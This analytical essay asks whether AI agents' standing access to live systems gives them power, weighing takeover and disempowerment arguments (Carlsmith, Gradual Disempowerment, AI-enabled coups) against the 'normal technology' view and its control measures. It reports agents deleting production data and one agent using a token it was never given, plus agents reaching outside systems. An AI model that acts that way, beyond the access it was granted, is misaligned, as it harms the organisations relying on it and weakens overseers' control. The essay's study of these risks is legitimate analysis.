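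Differences in question wording explain much of the remaining gap among large companies. McKinsey, which advises companies on adopting AI, reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, meaning they had moved beyond trials. In EMA's survey, 46% said they were scaling agentic AI across several departments. The two figures are close, although the surveys had different sponsors and samples. The 85% derived from the Alliance's survey is about twice as high because a company needs only one agent anywhere in production to be counted.

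A company could therefore answer yes to the Alliance's survey and no to McKinsey's without contradicting itself. If one team of six developers uses a coding agent with a production login, the company has an agent in production but isn't scaling agents. It could still lose a database, so the higher figure is the better guide to how many large companies are exposed to a mistake like the one at PocketOS, while the lower figure better reflects how much work agents do.

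## Whether standing access amounts to a position of power

Surveys can show roughly how many companies let agents reach live systems, but not whether that access gives an AI system any power. The argument that such access gives an AI system power has four steps, starting with how people come to hold power.

1. Much human power comes with a position and doesn't depend on unusual ability.
2. A position is largely a set of standing permissions that other people and systems act on.
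3. Deployed agents hold such permissions.
4. So an AI system that came to act against people's interests wouldn't have to start from nothing.

When a clerk at a land registry records a new owner, the house changes hands, because banks, courts and buyers treat the register as true. Her successor can do the same, even if he is worse at the job, but a far cleverer person without a login cannot. Ability still matters, since it helped the clerk get the post, and a clever outsider might trick her into recording a false sale, though she could record one herself just by logging in.

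The conclusion is only about how far a hostile system would have to go to gain power, not whether any system will ever be hostile. Several writers make stronger related claims, but they disagree about who would end up with the power.

### Delegation, power-seeking and coups

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to take it. They argue that these institutions have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to listen to wage earners, and a strike works because it stops the factory. If machines do the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. Companies then come under pressure to "delegate authority" to AI, since a firm that insists on close human oversight may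 lose out to one that doesn't. Something similar happened at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where human review thinned out as the number of pull requests tripled.

In the milder of the two outcomes the paper describes, people stay well off but make fewer of the decisions. Suppose an economy produces $100 and people decide how to spend $90 of it. If it grows to $1,000 and people decide how to spend $180, they control twice as much money, but their share has fallen from 90% to 18%. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and might end in human extinction, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

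That claim about whole economies goes much further than the four steps, and the evidence for it is thinner. The paper's own figures describe an economy that people still run. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument from position doesn't require that assumption, because a land registry that had dismissed its clerks would depend on its agent even if models never improved again.

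*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues from six premises, all set before 2070, that AI systems that try to gain power could cause an existential catastrophe. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy or persuasion. Second, companies and governments have strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems do seek power in these ways, causing over $1 trillion in damage. Fifth, this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, that outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.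 Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021, an estimate he called highly unstable, and at over 10% in May 2022.

An agent isn't power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense just because it holds a key that an administrator created for it, since somebody meant it to have the key. Standing access matters to Carlsmith's argument mainly because a power-seeking system that already has access needs to gain less to reach a dangerous amount of power. It doesn't make a system more likely to seek power.

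Carlsmith also separates ordinary damage from damage by a system that resists attempts to stop it. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. By that test the deletions at Amazon, PocketOS and SaaStr were accidents, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that an agent tried to keep its access afterwards. PocketOS's agent comes closest to his worry, because it found and used a token that nobody had given it for the job. Agents can also gain access without being granted it. In 2026, agents from more than one AI laboratory reached outside systems this way, including those of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, in an incident that LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses.

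*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses on the danger from people who command AI systems. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Leaders could do without that cooperation if they replaced those people with AI systems loyal only to them, and the leaders of an AI project could build in secret loyalties. In this account, a small group of people gains the power, and they need AI systems far more capable than an agent that issues refunds.

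Their argument does point to a gap in the four steps, which leave out the land clerk's power to refuse. If her minister tells her to sign over an opponent's house, she can say no, resign or call a journalist. A model may also refuse, but whoever runs the registry can then change its instructions or try another model.

### The case for treating AI as a tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this way of thinking in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will keep getting more capable and that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. But they think people can stop capable systems from acquiring much power. In their view, those who fear superintelligence give up on this too early and rely instead on alignment,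 the attempt to make an AI system act as people intend. The two sides therefore disagree more about how carelessly institutions will grant power than about what power is.

Engineers already have many of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, including narrow permissions, audits before and during use, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold, and changes designed to be reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that having a person approve every action will work, because they expect that either the person will approve actions without really checking them or the company will lose to a less careful rival. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers supports the prediction about careless approval.

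They also expect systems to earn access gradually, by doing well where mistakes do little harm before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. A system that takes commands too literally should therefore fail early. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would be rejected before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Adoption is also slow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. If agents spread at that pace, institutions will have time to notice mistakes and tighten permissions.

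A defender of this view can add that copies of the same model do not hold power jointly. A shop's refund agent and a bank's coding agent may run on the same model, but neither can use the other's access, and they share no plan. One fault could make both fail at once, but that correlated failure would not be a joint exercise of power. An agent is also easier to remove than the land clerk, who may have a contract, a union and a lawyer.

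Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their claims, which they say needs a separate analysis. They concede that one agent controlling almost every consumer device could accidentally cause catastrophic data loss, but they consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system and should stay there, so that it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that controlling AI without solving alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That may be right about what engineers can do, but EMA's survey suggests that most companies don't bother.

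Critics reply that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, not careful institutions. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this argument. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. This is good evidence that people take up AI without asking their employers, but weak evidence about access, since a doctor who types in a treatment plan doesn't give the chatbot permission to change a prescription. The argument applies better to coding agents that run under a developer's login, because one developer can give an agent access to a company's live systems without the company ever deciding to.

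The AI Futures Project also says its biggest disagreement is about AI self-improvement. It expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become capable enough to overcome most of these barriers. It thinks the most important adopters will be AI laboratories, governments and the military. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so the two sides are partly arguing about different institutions.

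*AI is not normal technology*, a later reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual impact doesn't make a technology normal. That is a fair point, because a technology could arrive slowly and still do what no earlier one could. The objection does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case about safety, which relies more on controls than on speed. They say that a reader can accept their economic argument without the safety one, or the reverse. *AI is not normal technology* also accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct, though for other reasons.

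Narayanan has since raised a difficulty for his own side. In *Up the Stack* (2026), he and Kapur describe AI companies moving from selling models to selling products built on them, and warn that customers may become locked in. A customer can then find an agent hard to do without, even if it is easy to switch off. Public protection may also lag. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues for resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, over emergency restrictions on AI companies, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it.

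### Permissions without influence, and influence without permissions

The cases leave little doubt that some agents hold consequential permissions. Amazon's Kiro worked under a role that could delete a live service. PocketOS's agent found a token that gave it access to a whole hosting account. Replit gave its agent a connection to SaaStr's live database as part of the setup. Klarna's assistant handles refunds and disputes for millions of customers, though Klarna hasn't said whether the assistant can issue refunds itself.

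Other cases favour the ordinary-tool view. Stripe's minions need someone else to approve their work. The payment token in ChatGPT's checkout was good for one purchase and then expired. A human thief used Drift's tokens to take records from hundreds of companies, without the AI making any decision.

Defining a position as a set of permissions fits the cases less well. Albania's Diella has a ministerial title but no known permission to decide a tender. Staff at the US health department can question a model in a browser, but most have no agent that could act on its answers. The software in the Medicare pilot doesn't seem to have write access to payment records, yet the claims processors must follow the decisions it helps to produce. At the Pentagon, Claude mostly wrote text for people to read, yet the department needed seven months to remove it.

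A position therefore consists of permissions and other people's reliance on whoever fills it, and an AI system can have either one alone. The argument is weaker when it relies on a credential as proof of power, because it may be that nobody's work depends on that credential. It is stronger for a system that only gives advice, because people can come to depend on the advice even if the system has no credential to revoke.

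Whether an agent would use its position for an aim of its own remains largely untested, and the public record of these cases doesn't show one doing so. An agent with such an aim could already reach anything from a single payment to a company's entire production data, depending on its access. If Anthropic's usage records are a guide, most agents probably have access nearer the low end of that range.

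### Whose position it would be

Even if standing access is a position of power, it's unclear who holds it. An administrator usually grants it to a company's product rather than to a particular model. If a shop switches its refund agent from Claude to GPT, the access key and the 50-dollar refund limit stay the same, much as a registry login passes from one clerk to the next.

The model is still a candidate for holding this power, because its tendencies largely determine what the agent does in the seconds when nobody is watching. The provider is another. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from every customer in one evening, though it couldn't open their databases. A provider that also sells the finished agent may hold its customers' credentials too, as Drift's owner did. The deploying organisation is also a candidate, because it granted the access and can end it. The appeals judges in Amazon's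 case against Perplexity reasoned similarly, treating the shopping agent as a tool and the customer as the one who entered Amazon's servers.

Whether standing access amounts to a position of power matters more to some of these arguments than to others. Kulveit and colleagues can leave the question open, because their argument requires only that people no longer have the influence. Carlsmith's argument requires an AI system with its own objectives. A key that stays valid through three changes of model fits that argument badly, because each new model may have different objectives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are concerned with whoever can choose the model and write its instructions.
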